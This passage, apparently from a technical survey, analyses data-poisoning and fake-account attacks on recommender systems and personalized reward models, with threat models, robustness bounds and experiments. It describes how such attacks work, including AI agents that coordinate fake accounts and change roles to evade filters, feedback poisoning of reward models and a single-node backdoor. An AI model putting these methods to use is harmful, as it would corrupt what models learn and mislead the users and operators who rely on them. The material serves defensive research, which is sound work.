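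Mobasher and colleagues tested this on 943 MovieLens users. Their group was people who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of five well-known horror films, such as *Alien* and *Psycho*. When fake profiles made up 1% of the total, the item-based system recommended the target film to members of the group far more often than to users in general. The effect grew as they defined the group more narrowly, but it was already strong among people who liked any two of the films. An average over all users would understate the harm to this group.

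A **love/hate attack** needs no knowledge. To demote an item, the fake user gives it the lowest rating and gives randomly chosen fillers the highest. This exploits the way user-based systems adjust for generous and strict raters. The fake user in the table has an average of 4, so its one-star rating of the target counts as three points below average, while Ben's two stars count as only 1.2 below his. Swapping the highest and lowest ratings turns this into a promotion attack.

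### From templates to learned profiles

These recipes are easy to copy, but defenders can learn their patterns too. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, describe how researchers moved on to profiles that a computer optimizes for a particular system. The attacker looks for the fake data $D_f$ that solves

$$\max_{D_f} \; A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D \cup D_f)$$

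Here D is the honest data, L is the loss the recommender minimizes in training, and A measures the attacker's success after training. In practice, the attacker repeatedly proposes fake ratings, trains a model on them, checks the result and adjusts the ratings. The real model is usually hidden, so the attacker trains a substitute instead.

A 2016 method called SGLD used this approach to both promote an item and degrade other predictions. Starting in 2018, other researchers adapted it to graph-based recommenders. Later methods trained neural networks to generate realistic profiles, or used reinforcement learning to find effective ones. One of them, CopyAttack, copies the profiles of real users from another platform, so its fillers reflect those users' tastes.

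The newest attacks use language models. Nguyen and colleagues built a system that needs no prior training, in which a coordinating program manages a group of AI agents, each with its own account. Some agents promote the target while others behave normally or stay inactive, and the coordinator changes their roles when the service seems to be filtering them. In tests on several recommenders, the system promoted target items more than earlier methods did with the same number of fake users, and it made the tested detectors less effective. The attack is black-box, but it depends on observing changes in the recommendations to its own accounts. Updating the model rarely, or delaying the effect of new accounts' ratings, would slow this feedback.

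Surveys disagree about how to classify these attacks. Gunes, Kaleli and colleagues (2014), in *Shilling attacks against recommender systems*, proposed new dimensions for classifying hand-designed attacks. Two 2024 surveys from largely the same group also classify attacks differently. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, use three overlapping categories: attacks that exploit a particular component, those that pursue a particular goal, and those that work within limited capabilities. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe four stages in which an attacker chooses a goal, assesses capabilities, analyzes the system, and corrupts either its data or its training updates.

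GSPAttack, a method for attacking graph-based recommenders, is classified differently in each scheme. The three-category survey lists it as an attack on a component, because it exploits the graph. The four-stage survey classifies it as a targeted attack that corrupts data using a limited number of fake users. Nguyen and colleagues call it gray-box, because it relies on a substitute model. All three descriptions are correct, but an operator should probably start from the attackers' capabilities, because it can change how many accounts they get, what they see and what they may rate, but not what they want.

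### Translating the attacks into preference labels

A preference label shows which response the user preferred but, unlike a star rating, not how much they liked either one. If the films in the table were responses to one prompt, Ana's 5 for Horror 1 and 2 for Comedy 1 would become the label "Horror 1 over Comedy 1". A profile still has four parts. The target part contains labels favoring the target response, the selected and filler parts contain labels on other pairs, and the unrated part is every pair the fake user skips or never sees.

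The segment attack carries over best after the change. Its profile in the table ranks both horror films above both comedies, which gives four labels. Ana would agree with all four and Cara with none. In a chat service, the targeted group might be people who like short answers with code. As with CoPL's experts, the attacker would imitate the group on ordinary pairs and lie only about the target response.

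The average attack becomes voting with the majority. Film sites publish average ratings, but a chat service has no obvious reason to publish its vote counts. The attacker can still often guess the majority's choice, for example when one answer is plainly wrong. The disguise is less precise, though, because the fillers that the average profile rates 3 are tied and yield no labels between them. The profile's only labels among non-target films put Hit above each of the other four.

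In a random attack, the fake user chooses at random in every pair that does not include the target. The fake user therefore agrees with any other user on these pairs about half the time, and a model that detects consistent preferences would detect only the one for the target.

The main mechanism of the love/hate attack doesn't work on preference labels, because they have no rating scale and so no personal average to exploit. The fillers in the table's love/hate profile all have the same rating, so the profile yields no preferences among them, only labels against the target. These labels still do damage when the model fits shared parameters to them, but the account has no other labels to disguise it.

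The bandwagon attack depends on items that thousands of people have rated. A service where every prompt is new has no exact counterpart to these items, since each pair of responses may get only one label from one person. Exceptions include a fixed set of pairs, like CoPL's, and opening questions that every new user answers. Elsewhere, an attacker can only imitate popular tastes, such as preferring correct answers to wrong ones. Labels that match these tastes make an account look normal but do not place it near any particular group.

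New prompts also change the attacker's target. Promoting a single response is pointless if nobody will see it again, so the attacker has to promote a kind of response, such as answers that recommend a certain product. The model must be able to recognize that kind in new text. On the other hand, each new response has few or no honest labels of its own, like an obscure film with few ratings.

Studies of preference data differ in how the attacker introduces false labels. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change the labels on existing pairs from attacks that add new pairs. Fake users can only add new pairs. If 100 honest users all prefer a to b, adding five labels for b reduces the margin from 100 to 95, but switching five existing labels reduces it to 90. An experiment that flips 5% of labels therefore overstates the effect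 of adding the same number of labels to such a pair.

### Who chooses the comparisons

When the platform assigns comparisons at random, as in CoPL, an attacker can't concentrate labels on a chosen target, even if that target is a whole kind of response. Suppose 10,000 honest users give 8 labels each, and 2% of all pairs involve the kind of response an attacker wants to promote. The honest users supply 1,600 labels on such pairs. If 100 fake users also give 8 labels each and can choose what to label, they can add 800 more, a third of the total. If the platform assigns the pairs, the fake users label only about 16 such pairs, or about 1% of the total, matching their share of all users.

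Chat services usually lack this protection, because users write their own prompts. They have a different one, which Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) include in their threat model in *LLM Hypnosis*. An ordinary user chooses the prompt and the feedback, but the language model writes the response, so an attacker can reward a target response only if the model produces it. Hillel and colleagues note that people have considered user feedback low-risk partly for this reason, and partly because they expected many honest users to dilute any false labels. Their experiments showed that carefully chosen prompts can overcome the restriction, so a threat model shouldn't treat it as a barrier.

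### Fake accounts, real people and exaggeration

False labels can come from three kinds of source, which call for different defenses.

Each fake account takes money or effort to run, and identity checks increase the amount needed. An attacker's accounts often share traces such as timing or overlapping choices. Su, Zeng and Chen already treated coordinated groups as a separate problem in *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System* (2005). The agents in Nguyen and colleagues' system can vary their behavior to leave fewer traces.

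Coordinated real people pass identity checks. Members of a fan community might label everything honestly except the responses their organizer asked them to support, so their filler labels reflect real preferences. If they sincerely prefer the responses they were asked to support, they are honest users and the campaign is not poisoning, although it still changes whose preferences the model learns.

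A single user may also exaggerate their preferences to get better service. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, people with a mild preference still pick the response they like less fairly often. Someone who never does, in order to make their preference clearer, appears to have a much stronger one. One such user has little effect on a pooled model, but thousands with the same incentive can shift it without ever contacting each other.

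Unusual or unwelcome feedback does not prove any of these. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a case from real chat logs in which a user gave positive feedback after the model broke its safety rules. The feedback may well have been sincere. A service has good reason not to train on it, but excluding it requires a rule about content, because a search for fake accounts could miss it.

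### An example threat model

The following threat model is for an imaginary chat service where 10,000 users rate answers, giving about 8 labels each. The service retrains a personalized reward model every month.

| Question | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Promote answers that recommend one paid software library, among users who ask for programming help | A seller gains most from likely buyers |
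| What does the attacker know? | The general design of the model and the answers shown to the attacker's own accounts, but no other user's labels or embedding | Designs are often public, while user data should not be |
| How many accounts? | 100, or about 1% of all users; tests also use 25 and 500 | Lam and Riedl found large effects at 0.3% to 1.3% |
| How many labels per account? | 8, some of them honest-looking | More would stand out |
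| Who chooses the prompts? | The attacker | Users type whatever they like |
| Who writes the responses? | The service's language model, though the attacker can influence it through the prompt | This follows Hillel and colleagues |
| Can the attacker adapt? | Yes, after each monthly update | The attacker's own accounts show whether the attack is working |
| Who else sends misleading labels? | A group of 100 real programmers who support the library, tested separately | Identity checks would not stop them |
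| What is out of scope? | Stolen accounts, and employees who alter stored labels | These need ordinary security measures |

Under these assumptions, at most 800 of about 80,800 labels, or about 1%, are false. The operator should measure success among programmers as well as across all users, since a segment attack may barely change the overall average. A second run with randomly assigned comparisons would show how much of the risk comes from letting users choose their prompts.

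## Calculating how far manipulated data can move honest users on average

In the example threat model, 1% of users are fake and each user gives about 8 labels. For one class of recommender systems, a theorem limits how far such an attack can move predictions, even if the attacker has seen all the honest data. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, prove that the average distortion of an honest user's predictions is at most

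$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

where r is the share of user profiles that are fake and n is the number of items the honest user has rated. The theorem dates from 2009, when the same researchers circulated a working paper with the same title (Van Roy and Yan, 2009).

### What distortion means

Distortion compares two versions of a model, one trained only on honest users' data and one trained on everything, including the fake profiles. An honest user rates items one at a time, and both versions predict each rating in advance by giving a probability to every possible answer. Yan and Van Roy measure the gap between the two predictions, p and q, with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

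$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The divergence is zero when p and q agree and grows as q gives less probability to answers that are likely under p. Distortion is the average divergence over the user's first n predictions. The calculation treats the honest version as correct by assuming that the user's ratings follow its predictions.

The theorem allows any finite set of ratings, so it covers preference labels if we treat each fixed pair of responses as an item with two possible ratings.

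### Why the limit holds

The theorem applies to linear algorithms. An algorithm is linear if training it on two groups of users together gives the weighted average of what it would learn from each group alone. If P is what it learns from honest users and F is what it learns from fake ones, the poisoned model is

$$Q = (1-r)P + rF$$

P, F and Q each give a probability to every complete profile, meaning a full set of ratings for all items. The proof has four steps:

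1. Q gives any complete profile x a probability of at least $(1-r)P(x)$, because fake users can add probability to the mixture but can't remove the honest part.
2. The ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ is therefore at most $1/(1-r)$. If 10% of profiles are fake, it is at most 1.11.
3. The divergence between P and Q is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most $\ln(1/(1-r))$, or 0.105 in the example.
4. The divergence over complete profiles equals the sum of the expected divergences of the one-at-a-time predictions. None of these is negative, so the first n add up to no more than the total. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

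An attacker can therefore cause up to a fixed total amount of distortion across all of a user's predictions. Van Roy and Yan point out that this limit is roughly r when r is small.

The distortion fades as a user gives more ratings, because they provide evidence of whether P or F fits that user better. With 10% fake profiles, the odds that a new user resembles F rather than P start at 1 to 9. Each rating that is twice as likely under P as under F halves those odds. After three such ratings, the odds are 1 to 72, and the fake data has 1.4% of the weight in the next prediction.

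### From distortion to lost accuracy

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the limit into a root-mean-square (RMS) change in the predicted rating, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{RMS distortion} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

For yes-or-no predictions, Yan and Van Roy also use this as a limit on lost accuracy. In their example, 10% of the data is fake and the system would be right 80% of the time without an attack. With 21 ratings, the formula gives $\sqrt{0.105/42}$, or about 0.05, so accuracy would be at least about 75%. They suggest that a service could ask new users for 21 ratings before recommending anything. The formula limits the average loss over the first 21 predictions, not the loss on the 22nd. Because the budget is fixed, the same limit holds for the average over any 21 predictions, including the next 21.

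The table gives the limit in percentage points of accuracy for other cases.

| Ratings from the honest user | 1% fake | 10% fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 23.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| 21 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The last step, from RMS distortion to accuracy, can underestimate the loss. Suppose the honest version gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and the poisoned version gives it 0.49. The prediction has moved by only 0.11, but the system now answers "no" and is right 40% of the time instead of 60%. A flipped answer can lower accuracy by up to twice the shift that caused it, so it is safer to double the figures in the table. This raises the limit for the example threat model from 2.5 points to about 5.

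### Why nearest-neighbor methods escape the limit

A nearest-neighbor recommender predicts a user's rating from the few stored profiles most similar to that user's. Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which an attacker can keep distorting its predictions no matter how many ratings an honest user gives.

In this case, all honest users like odd-numbered items and dislike even-numbered ones. Items are paired (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), and each user rates both items in a pair or neither. Every possible selection of pairs occurs in exactly one honest profile. For each honest profile, the attacker creates a copy that keeps all its ratings and rates the remaining items opposite to honest users' preferences, so half of all profiles are fake.

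Now an honest user rates the items in order, and the system predicts their rating of the next odd-numbered item. The nearest neighbors fall into three groups of equal size: honest users who rated the item, fake copies of those users, and fake profiles that filled a blank at that item. The first two groups give it a 1 and the third gives it a 0, so the prediction is 2/3 when it should be 1. The system then predicts the following even-numbered item correctly, because the user's latest rating excludes the third group. But the same three groups form again at the next pair, each half as large.

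The RMS distortion is therefore $1/(3\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.24, for any even number of ratings. At the same attack size, the limit for a linear algorithm is 0.21 after 8 ratings and 0.09 after 40. More ratings reduce the numbers of honest and fake neighbors at the same rate, whereas in a linear algorithm they reduce the weight of the fake data. Yan and Van Roy concede that someone could design a nearest-neighbor method that handles this case, but it would be hard to know whether that method handled every other case.

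### A test on Netflix ratings

Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on film ratings from Netflix. They took 5,000 users with about 200,000 ratings of 500 films, trained on 4,000 of the users and predicted the ratings of the other 1,000. They added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles to the training set, making up 10%, 30% or 50% of it. Every fake user gave top ratings to the same 250 films, imitated the usual spread of ratings on the rest, and left as many films unrated as honest users did.

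The linear algorithm was a kernel density estimator, in which each stored profile adds probability to tastes close to its own. The second algorithm, naive Bayes, sorts users into types and behaves almost linearly when it has enough data. Both stayed below the theoretical limit at all three attack sizes. The third algorithm, which used the ten nearest neighbors, far exceeded it. On Netflix's five-star scale, the limit after 40 ratings is about 0.15 stars with 10% fake profiles and 0.37 stars with 50%.

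Resistance to manipulation did not make the robust algorithms less accurate. For users with long histories, naive Bayes had the lowest prediction error of the three algorithms on honest data, and the nearest-neighbor method had the highest.

For users with short histories, however, naive Bayes was more vulnerable than the kernel method. Yan and Van Roy attribute this to how the algorithms treat missing ratings. Suppose half of the honest users like every item and the other half have rated nothing. An equal number of fake users then join, of whom half dislike everything and half have rated nothing. A nearest-neighbor method ignores the blanks, so its first prediction for a new user falls from 1 to 1/2. The kernel method counts each blank as a possible like or dislike, so its prediction starts near 3/4 and falls to 1/2, about half as far. An attacker can shift predictions less when the model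 is less confident about items that few people have rated.

### What the average leaves out

The limit is an average over items, and Van Roy and Yan state that it guarantees nothing about any single item. They chose an average partly because they would still call a system reasonably robust if an attack distorted one product's rating but no others. The limit is therefore of little use when the attacker wants to promote only one product.

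Even in a linear algorithm, a segment attack can shift predictions for one group much more than it shifts the average. Suppose 1% of users are fake and imitate a group that makes up 10% of honest users, lying only about the target response. A real member's labels soon rule out the other honest users, but they can't rule out the fake ones. For that member, the weight of the fake data rises from 1% to $0.01/(0.01+0.099)$, or about 9%. If the group would choose the target 30% of the time, the model predicts 36%, and further labels don't bring it back down. The average barely moves because the attack targets only one response and a tenth of the users.

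The assumption that honest users follow the honest model's predictions is also weakest for people with rare tastes. If few honest profiles resemble theirs, the fake data may fit them better than the honest data does.

The theorem covers only linear algorithms, which is a more serious problem for personalized reward models. Yan and Van Roy show that every linear algorithm is a kernel density estimator, so each stored profile contributes separately and no other profile can change its contribution. In CoPL, from Choi and colleagues, message passing lets fake users alter what honest users contribute, so the exact theorem does not apply. As published, CoPL's average for new users nearly copies the single best match, which makes that step closer to a nearest-neighbor method.

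Yan and Van Roy prove a weaker version of this result for asymptotically linear algorithms, which approach linear behavior as the data grows. They show that methods based on principal component analysis belong to this class under certain assumptions about the data. This is mildly encouraging for weight-vector models such as LoRe, which also describe users by a few shared directions. But nobody has shown that LoRe or graph-based reward models such as CoPL belong to the class. The weaker result also assumes that the attacker draws fake profiles at random from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts them to the honest data.

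### Later bounds

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Matrix completion with column manipulation*, address something closer to the single-target problem. They ask when an algorithm can exactly recover the structure behind a ratings table despite fake users. If honest users each rate a share p of the items and k underlying tastes explain their ratings, every algorithm can fail once the ratio of fake to honest users reaches

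$$\frac{2p}{\mu k}$$

where $\mu$ is at least 1 and is larger when the information is concentrated in a few users or items. If p is 1%, k is 5 and $\mu$ is 1, the ratio is 0.4%, or 40 fake users for every 10,000 honest ones. With a single taste, the reason is simple: the fake ratings of one item can outnumber the honest ones, and if the fake users are truthful about everything else, no algorithm can tell which group is lying. Sparse labels make this easier. The result is compatible with Yan and Van Roy's, because an attack can prevent exact recovery of one item while average distortion stays small. It does assume that fake users choose what they rate, which random assignment of pairs would prevent.

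Some newer methods give guarantees for individual users. *PORE* (2023) combines many recommenders and guarantees that a minimum number of a user's top recommendations will remain under any attack that uses up to a set number of fake users. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) extends this to recommenders that use graphs. It repeatedly deletes random users' ratings and random items, runs the recommender on what remains, and recommends the items that come up most often. The guarantee holds for any underlying recommender, so it might also apply to a preference graph, but it covers lists of items, not scores for new text.

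Other work studies the weight-vector structure directly, treating each user as a separate regression task. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) gives guarantees when the share of arbitrary, possibly malicious tasks is small. Huang, Feng and Ying (2025) drop that restriction in *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination*. They prove that, up to a constant factor, their method does at least as well for honest tasks as learning each one alone. In simulations, it did better than learning each one alone with up to 80% of tasks corrupted. However, each task needs at least about as many data points as features. The simulations used 100 data points for 50 features, or 150 for 80, whereas users of personalized reward models usually have far fewer labels than features.

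Two papers come closer to covering preference labels. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) covers generalized linear models, which include the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula when scores are weighted sums of fixed features. It relaxes an earlier requirement that the data vary enough in every feature direction. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) bounds the harm from adversarial label flips in RLHF by adding a penalty proportional to the amount of corruption, but it assumes one reward function for everyone.

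### New users and short histories

Users with short histories are the most exposed to broad attacks, because they have given the model little evidence against the fake data. They also have the most to lose if an operator stops pooling. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, calculate how much a participant should rely on others when some of them are adversarial. In their simplest case, each participant estimates an average by combining their own data with a robust summary of everyone's. The weight on the summary that minimizes their error bound is approximately

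$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2/m}{(1+\kappa)\,\sigma^2/m + d^2 + \kappa\Delta^2}$$

where m is the number of the participant's own data points, $\sigma^2$ is their noise, d is the participant's distance from the honest average, $\Delta^2$ is the spread among honest participants, and $\kappa$ reflects how much error adversaries can cause in the summary. With values from the paper's simulations ($\sigma$ = 15, d and $\Delta$ about 2, one participant in six adversarial) and $\kappa$ set to 1/6, someone with 8 data points should put 75% of the weight on the pool. With 200 data points, the figure falls to 19%.

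In one simulation, a quarter of the participants were adversarial, and the best mix of a user's own data and pooled data still had half the error of using only the user's own. Reward models are more complicated than averages, but a service should probably still reduce pooling as a user's history grows, and accept that newcomers will depend on other people's data.

An operator can use Yan and Van Roy's formula as a rough guide to how many labels to collect before personalizing. For a graph-based model, that number is a planning assumption that needs to be tested separately for users with shorter and longer histories. The opening questions also matter. A label reduces the influence of fake users only if they would have answered differently from the honest user, so fixed questions with obvious answers increase the number of labels without adding protection.

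The operator can also supply trusted labels. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proves that a few of one's own ratings can be enough to find items nearly as good as the best in a collection, even when many of the other raters are unreliable or colluding. The proof relies on assigning items to raters at random.

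## Estimating the damage when preferences pass through a graph

Yan and Van Roy's limit on distortion does not cover models that pass messages through a graph, so estimates of the damage have to come from experiments. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a personalized reward model built on a preference graph. The closest evidence comes from recommender systems that use graphs of users and items, and from graph neural networks that classify nodes.

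### Attacking a model that retrains

On a graph, fake feedback consists of extra edges. The attacker faces the same two-level optimization problem as with fake ratings, with the edges chosen at the outer level and the model retrained on them at the inner level. Researchers usually measure success as the share of honest users who see the target item. In most studies, the attacker can add one fake user for every hundred honest ones, and each fake user can have only a limited number of edges.

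The attacker can't solve the problem exactly because an edge either exists or doesn't, so small adjustments can't improve a profile. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one film dataset in which a fake user could choose 38 of 3,232 films, which allows more than $10^{88}$ profiles. Scoring each one would require a full training run. The score also changes abruptly, since a target that climbs from 900th to 60th place still doesn't appear in a list of 50.

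Researchers therefore solve an easier problem. They let each possible edge take any value between 0 and 1, replace the discontinuous score with a smooth one, follow its slope to better edge values, and finally keep only the edges with the highest values. If the attacker doesn't know the real model, the inner level uses a substitute trained on the same or similar data. These methods are approximate, so a published result shows only the damage that one search found, and a better search might do more with the same number of accounts.

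### Early attacks on graphs

In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018) attacked a recommender that uses a random walk rather than a neural network. The walk starts at a user and follows the edges of the graph, favoring those with high ratings. At each step it has a 30% chance of jumping back to that user. The system recommends the unrated items that the walk visits most often.

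The researchers added fake users one at a time. For each fake user, they searched for the ten filler items that would raise the target's visit rate for as many honest users as possible. They then gave those items typical ratings and the target the highest rating. The table shows the share of honest users who had an unpopular target in their top ten when there was one fake user for every hundred honest users.

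| Dataset | Ratings per honest user | No attack | Random fillers | Optimized fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Amazon videos | 10 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 5.8% |

The last figure is about 580 times the starting point, but mostly because the starting point was almost zero. The difference between the datasets is more informative. On the sparse video data, random fillers did more than half as much damage as optimized ones, while on the film data they did none. Fang and colleagues suggest that fake users can more easily resemble many people when everyone has few ratings. Part of the effect may simply be that the fake ratings, 11 per fake user, made up about 1% of the video data but only 0.1% of the film data. CoPL's simulated users gave 8 or 16 labels each, much closer to the video data.

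Attacks on graph neural networks began with a different task, predicting a node's class, such as the topic of a scientific paper, from its links and features. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), introduced Nettack, which tries to change the predicted class of one chosen node. It can alter the target node itself (a direct attack) or only other nodes (an influencer attack). Fake users would have to use an influencer attack, which relies on message passing to carry the effect to the target. Nettack also keeps the distribution of node degrees close to the original, so that the graph doesn't look tampered with.

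*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which aims to raise the error rate across the whole graph. Metattack trains a substitute model for 100 steps, then works backward through all of them to calculate how adding or removing each edge would have changed the final error. It makes the most damaging change and repeats the process. Changing 5% of the edges raised the error of a standard graph network from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, a citation network, and from 6.4% to 22.5% on a network of political blogs. On CiteSeer, another citation network, Metattack raised the error from 28.5% to 34.6%, while Nettack, which was not designed for this purpose, raised it to 31.9%. After Metattack's changes to CiteSeer, the graph network did worse than a simple model that ignored the links.

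In another experiment by Zügner and Günnemann, the harm from poisoning was almost entirely in the learned weights. They changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML. A network trained on the clean graph was right 85% of the time on that graph and 83% of the time on the poisoned one. A network trained on the poisoned graph was right only 52% of the time on the clean one. If the same holds for CoPL, whose message passing also uses learned matrices, an operator who found fake accounts and deleted their edges would also have to retrain the model.

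Metattack is less constrained than fake users because it can add or remove an edge between any two nodes, including honest ones. About 80% of its changes were additions, though, and most of these linked nodes of different classes.

### Contrastive learning and the promotion of unpopular items

Contrastive learning is an extra training objective that developers often add to graph recommenders when data are sparse. The model creates two slightly altered versions of the graph or its embeddings, for example by dropping random edges, and learns to keep each node's two embeddings close together and far from those of all other nodes. This usually improves accuracy and makes the model less sensitive to noise, so one might expect it to resist poisoning too.

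In *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared plain LightGCN with four contrastive recommenders (SSL4Rec, SGL, XSimGCL and RecDCL) on film ratings from DouBan, product reviews from Epinions and location check-ins from Gowalla. By default, they capped the number of fake users at 1% of real users and gave each fake user no more interactions than the average real one. The attacker wanted to promote ten items from the least popular 80%. Even when the fake users' profiles were built at random, the contrastive models promoted the target items more than LightGCN did, although their overall accuracy held steady.

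The 2025 paper shows LightGCN's results only as curves, but *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same group, reports the percentage of users who had target items in their top 50. On Epinions, random profiles produced rates of 0.42% with LightGCN and 0.82% to 1.61% with four contrastive models. The group's own attack, CLeaR, raised the rates to 0.95% with LightGCN and 3.42% to 5.56% with the contrastive models. Without an attack, the contrastive models showed the targets to almost nobody. Hit ratios differ between the two papers even for the same model and dataset, so they are comparable only within each paper.

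The researchers explain the difference through singular values. When all the embeddings are stacked into a matrix, its singular values measure how much the embeddings vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If a matrix with two directions has singular values of 10 and 1, the first direction accounts for 99% of the squared variation. If both values are 7, each direction accounts for half. LightGCN's singular values drop steeply after the first few. Active users and popular items cluster along those leading directions, and unpopular items are far from nearly everyone. Contrastive training pushes all nodes apart, which makes the singular values more even. An unpopular item then starts closer to many users, and a few fake edges can get it into their recommendation lists.

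Wang and colleagues support this with an upper bound on the contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{con}} < N\,(p_{\max} + \log N) - \sum_i p_i$$

N is the number of nodes. Each $p_i$ is the product of the i-th singular values of the two altered versions, and $p_{\max}$ is the largest of these products. The bound falls when the largest product shrinks and the sum of all the products grows, which favors values of similar size. The derivation assumes that the two versions vary along identical directions. Lowering the bound also doesn't guarantee a lower loss, so the argument makes the explanation plausible without proving it.

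CLeaR tested the idea by alternately retraining the model and adjusting the fake edges. It aims to flatten the singular values further and to lift the targets above the last item in each user's list. In the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, pursuing both aims always worked better than pursuing either alone. With flattening alone, CLeaR beat random profiles in only five of eight comparisons. The spread of the embeddings seems to help an attacker who also promotes the target directly, but to do much less by itself.

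Hiding the model from the attacker gave little protection. The basic version of CLeaR uses the recommender's parameters. When the researchers used a substitute model of a different design instead, the hit ratio on DouBan fell by 8% to 23%, depending on the victim. But the substitute was still trained on the real interaction data, which a chat service would normally keep private.

### Why overall accuracy can hide an attack

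The 2025 study measured overall accuracy by recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 50. The table gives its results for Epinions.

| Model | Recall, random profiles | Recall, CLeaR | Users shown a target, random profiles | Users shown a target, CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL4Rec | 0.2234 | 0.2233 | 1.64% | 2.24% |
| SGL | 0.2403 | 0.2400 | 1.06% | 2.46% |
| XSimGCL | 0.2372 | 0.2392 | 1.34% | 1.64% |
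| RecDCL | 0.2313 | 0.2318 | 1.15% | 1.75% |

With SGL, the stronger attack more than doubled the targets' exposure, to roughly 1,150 of 46,846 users, while recall changed by 0.0003. With two of the models, recall was slightly higher under the stronger attack. The pattern was similar on the other datasets, except that SGL's recall on DouBan fell from 0.148 to 0.133, a drop an operator would probably notice.

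The pattern arises because each place in a list contributes little to recall. A recall of 0.24 over 50 places averages about 0.005 per place, so a target that takes one place in 2.46% of users' lists lowers average recall by about 0.0001. Even if the target entered every user's list, recall would fall by only about 0.005.

Accuracy on preference labels would hide an attack in the same way. Suppose 2% of test pairs contain the kind of response an attacker wants to promote, and poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on those pairs from 62.6% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by about 0.45 percentage points, or by 0.11 points if the attack affects only one of four equal groups of users. The smaller drop is less than the 0.29-point difference in accuracy between two versions of CoPL's adapters. To detect the attack, an operator would have to guess what attackers might want to promote and measure accuracy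 on pairs containing such responses separately for each group.

### Unknown models, smaller attacks and chosen groups

Fake data that an attacker optimizes on a substitute model may work poorly on the real one. Xie and colleagues compare this to overfitting, and their method, SharpAP, tries to prevent it. Before each update to the fake data, SharpAP shifts the substitute's parameters slightly in the direction that most weakens the attack. It then adjusts the fake data to succeed even against this shifted model.

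The test of SharpAP used 6,014 MovieLens users, 60 fake accounts and a substitute model that has no graph. Without an attack, 4.17% of users had at least one of five target films in LightGCN's top 20. An earlier attack, RevAdv, raised this to 4.91%, and adding SharpAP raised it to 6.42%, about three times the gain from RevAdv alone. The attackers did not know which model they were attacking, but they had all the real interaction data.

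These experiments also complicate the claim that contrastive models are more vulnerable. The same attack added 2.25 percentage points on LightGCN but only 0.58 on SGL and 0.82 on SimGCL, a fourth contrastive model from the 2023 paper. LightGCN was again the most affected on check-in data from Gowalla, but SimGCL was the most affected on Amazon books. The choice of targets may explain some of the disagreement, because Xie and colleagues drew theirs from all items, whereas Wang and colleagues used unpopular ones. But when Xie's team repeated the MovieLens test with unpopular films, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.42 points on LightGCN and 0.44 on SGL. Whether contrastive models are more vulnerable therefore seems to depend on the data, the targets and the attack.

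Attackers can also target one group of users, which raises a question of fairness as well as security. Xie and colleagues promoted popular films to women while trying not to change men's recommendations. In LightGCN's top 20, the gap between women's and men's exposure to these films grew from 5.8 to 10.8 percentage points after the attack. An average over all users would obscure this change because only 28% of them were women.

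In these tests, the harm from fake users increased with their number of interactions up to a certain point and then decreased, perhaps because the extra interactions diluted the ones that mattered.

*IndirectAD*, by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports effects from far fewer accounts. Its fake users promote a second item that the intended audience already tends to like, and also interact with the target. The recommender learns to associate the two items, so the second item's popularity raises the target's ranking. On Amazon books, ten fake users, or 0.1%, moved the target from nobody's top 20 into the top 20 of 1.14% of the intended audience. With five fake users, it reached 0.38%.

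All of the published percentages for Amazon books are multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.14% probably stands for 12 people and 0.38% for four. On MovieLens, exposure rose from 5.82% to 6.20% with a single fake user, which is less than the difference between two measurements without any attack. The recommenders in these tests also did not use graph networks. The study still establishes that 1% is a convention among researchers and not a minimum that attackers need.

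*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most extreme claim. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that has no visible effect until the attacker uses it, in this case by connecting one fake user to the target items. According to the abstract, the target items' exposure reached at least 50% for 99% of target users, while recommendation quality changed by about 5%. The introduction describes the same result as reaching half of the target users in 99% of cases, which is a weaker claim.

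One account can do this only because the researchers trained the recommender and the fake user's embedding together. Someone who merely registers an account can't choose its embedding or take part in training, so the result matters more to an operator who installs a graph model from an outside supplier than to one who trains their own.

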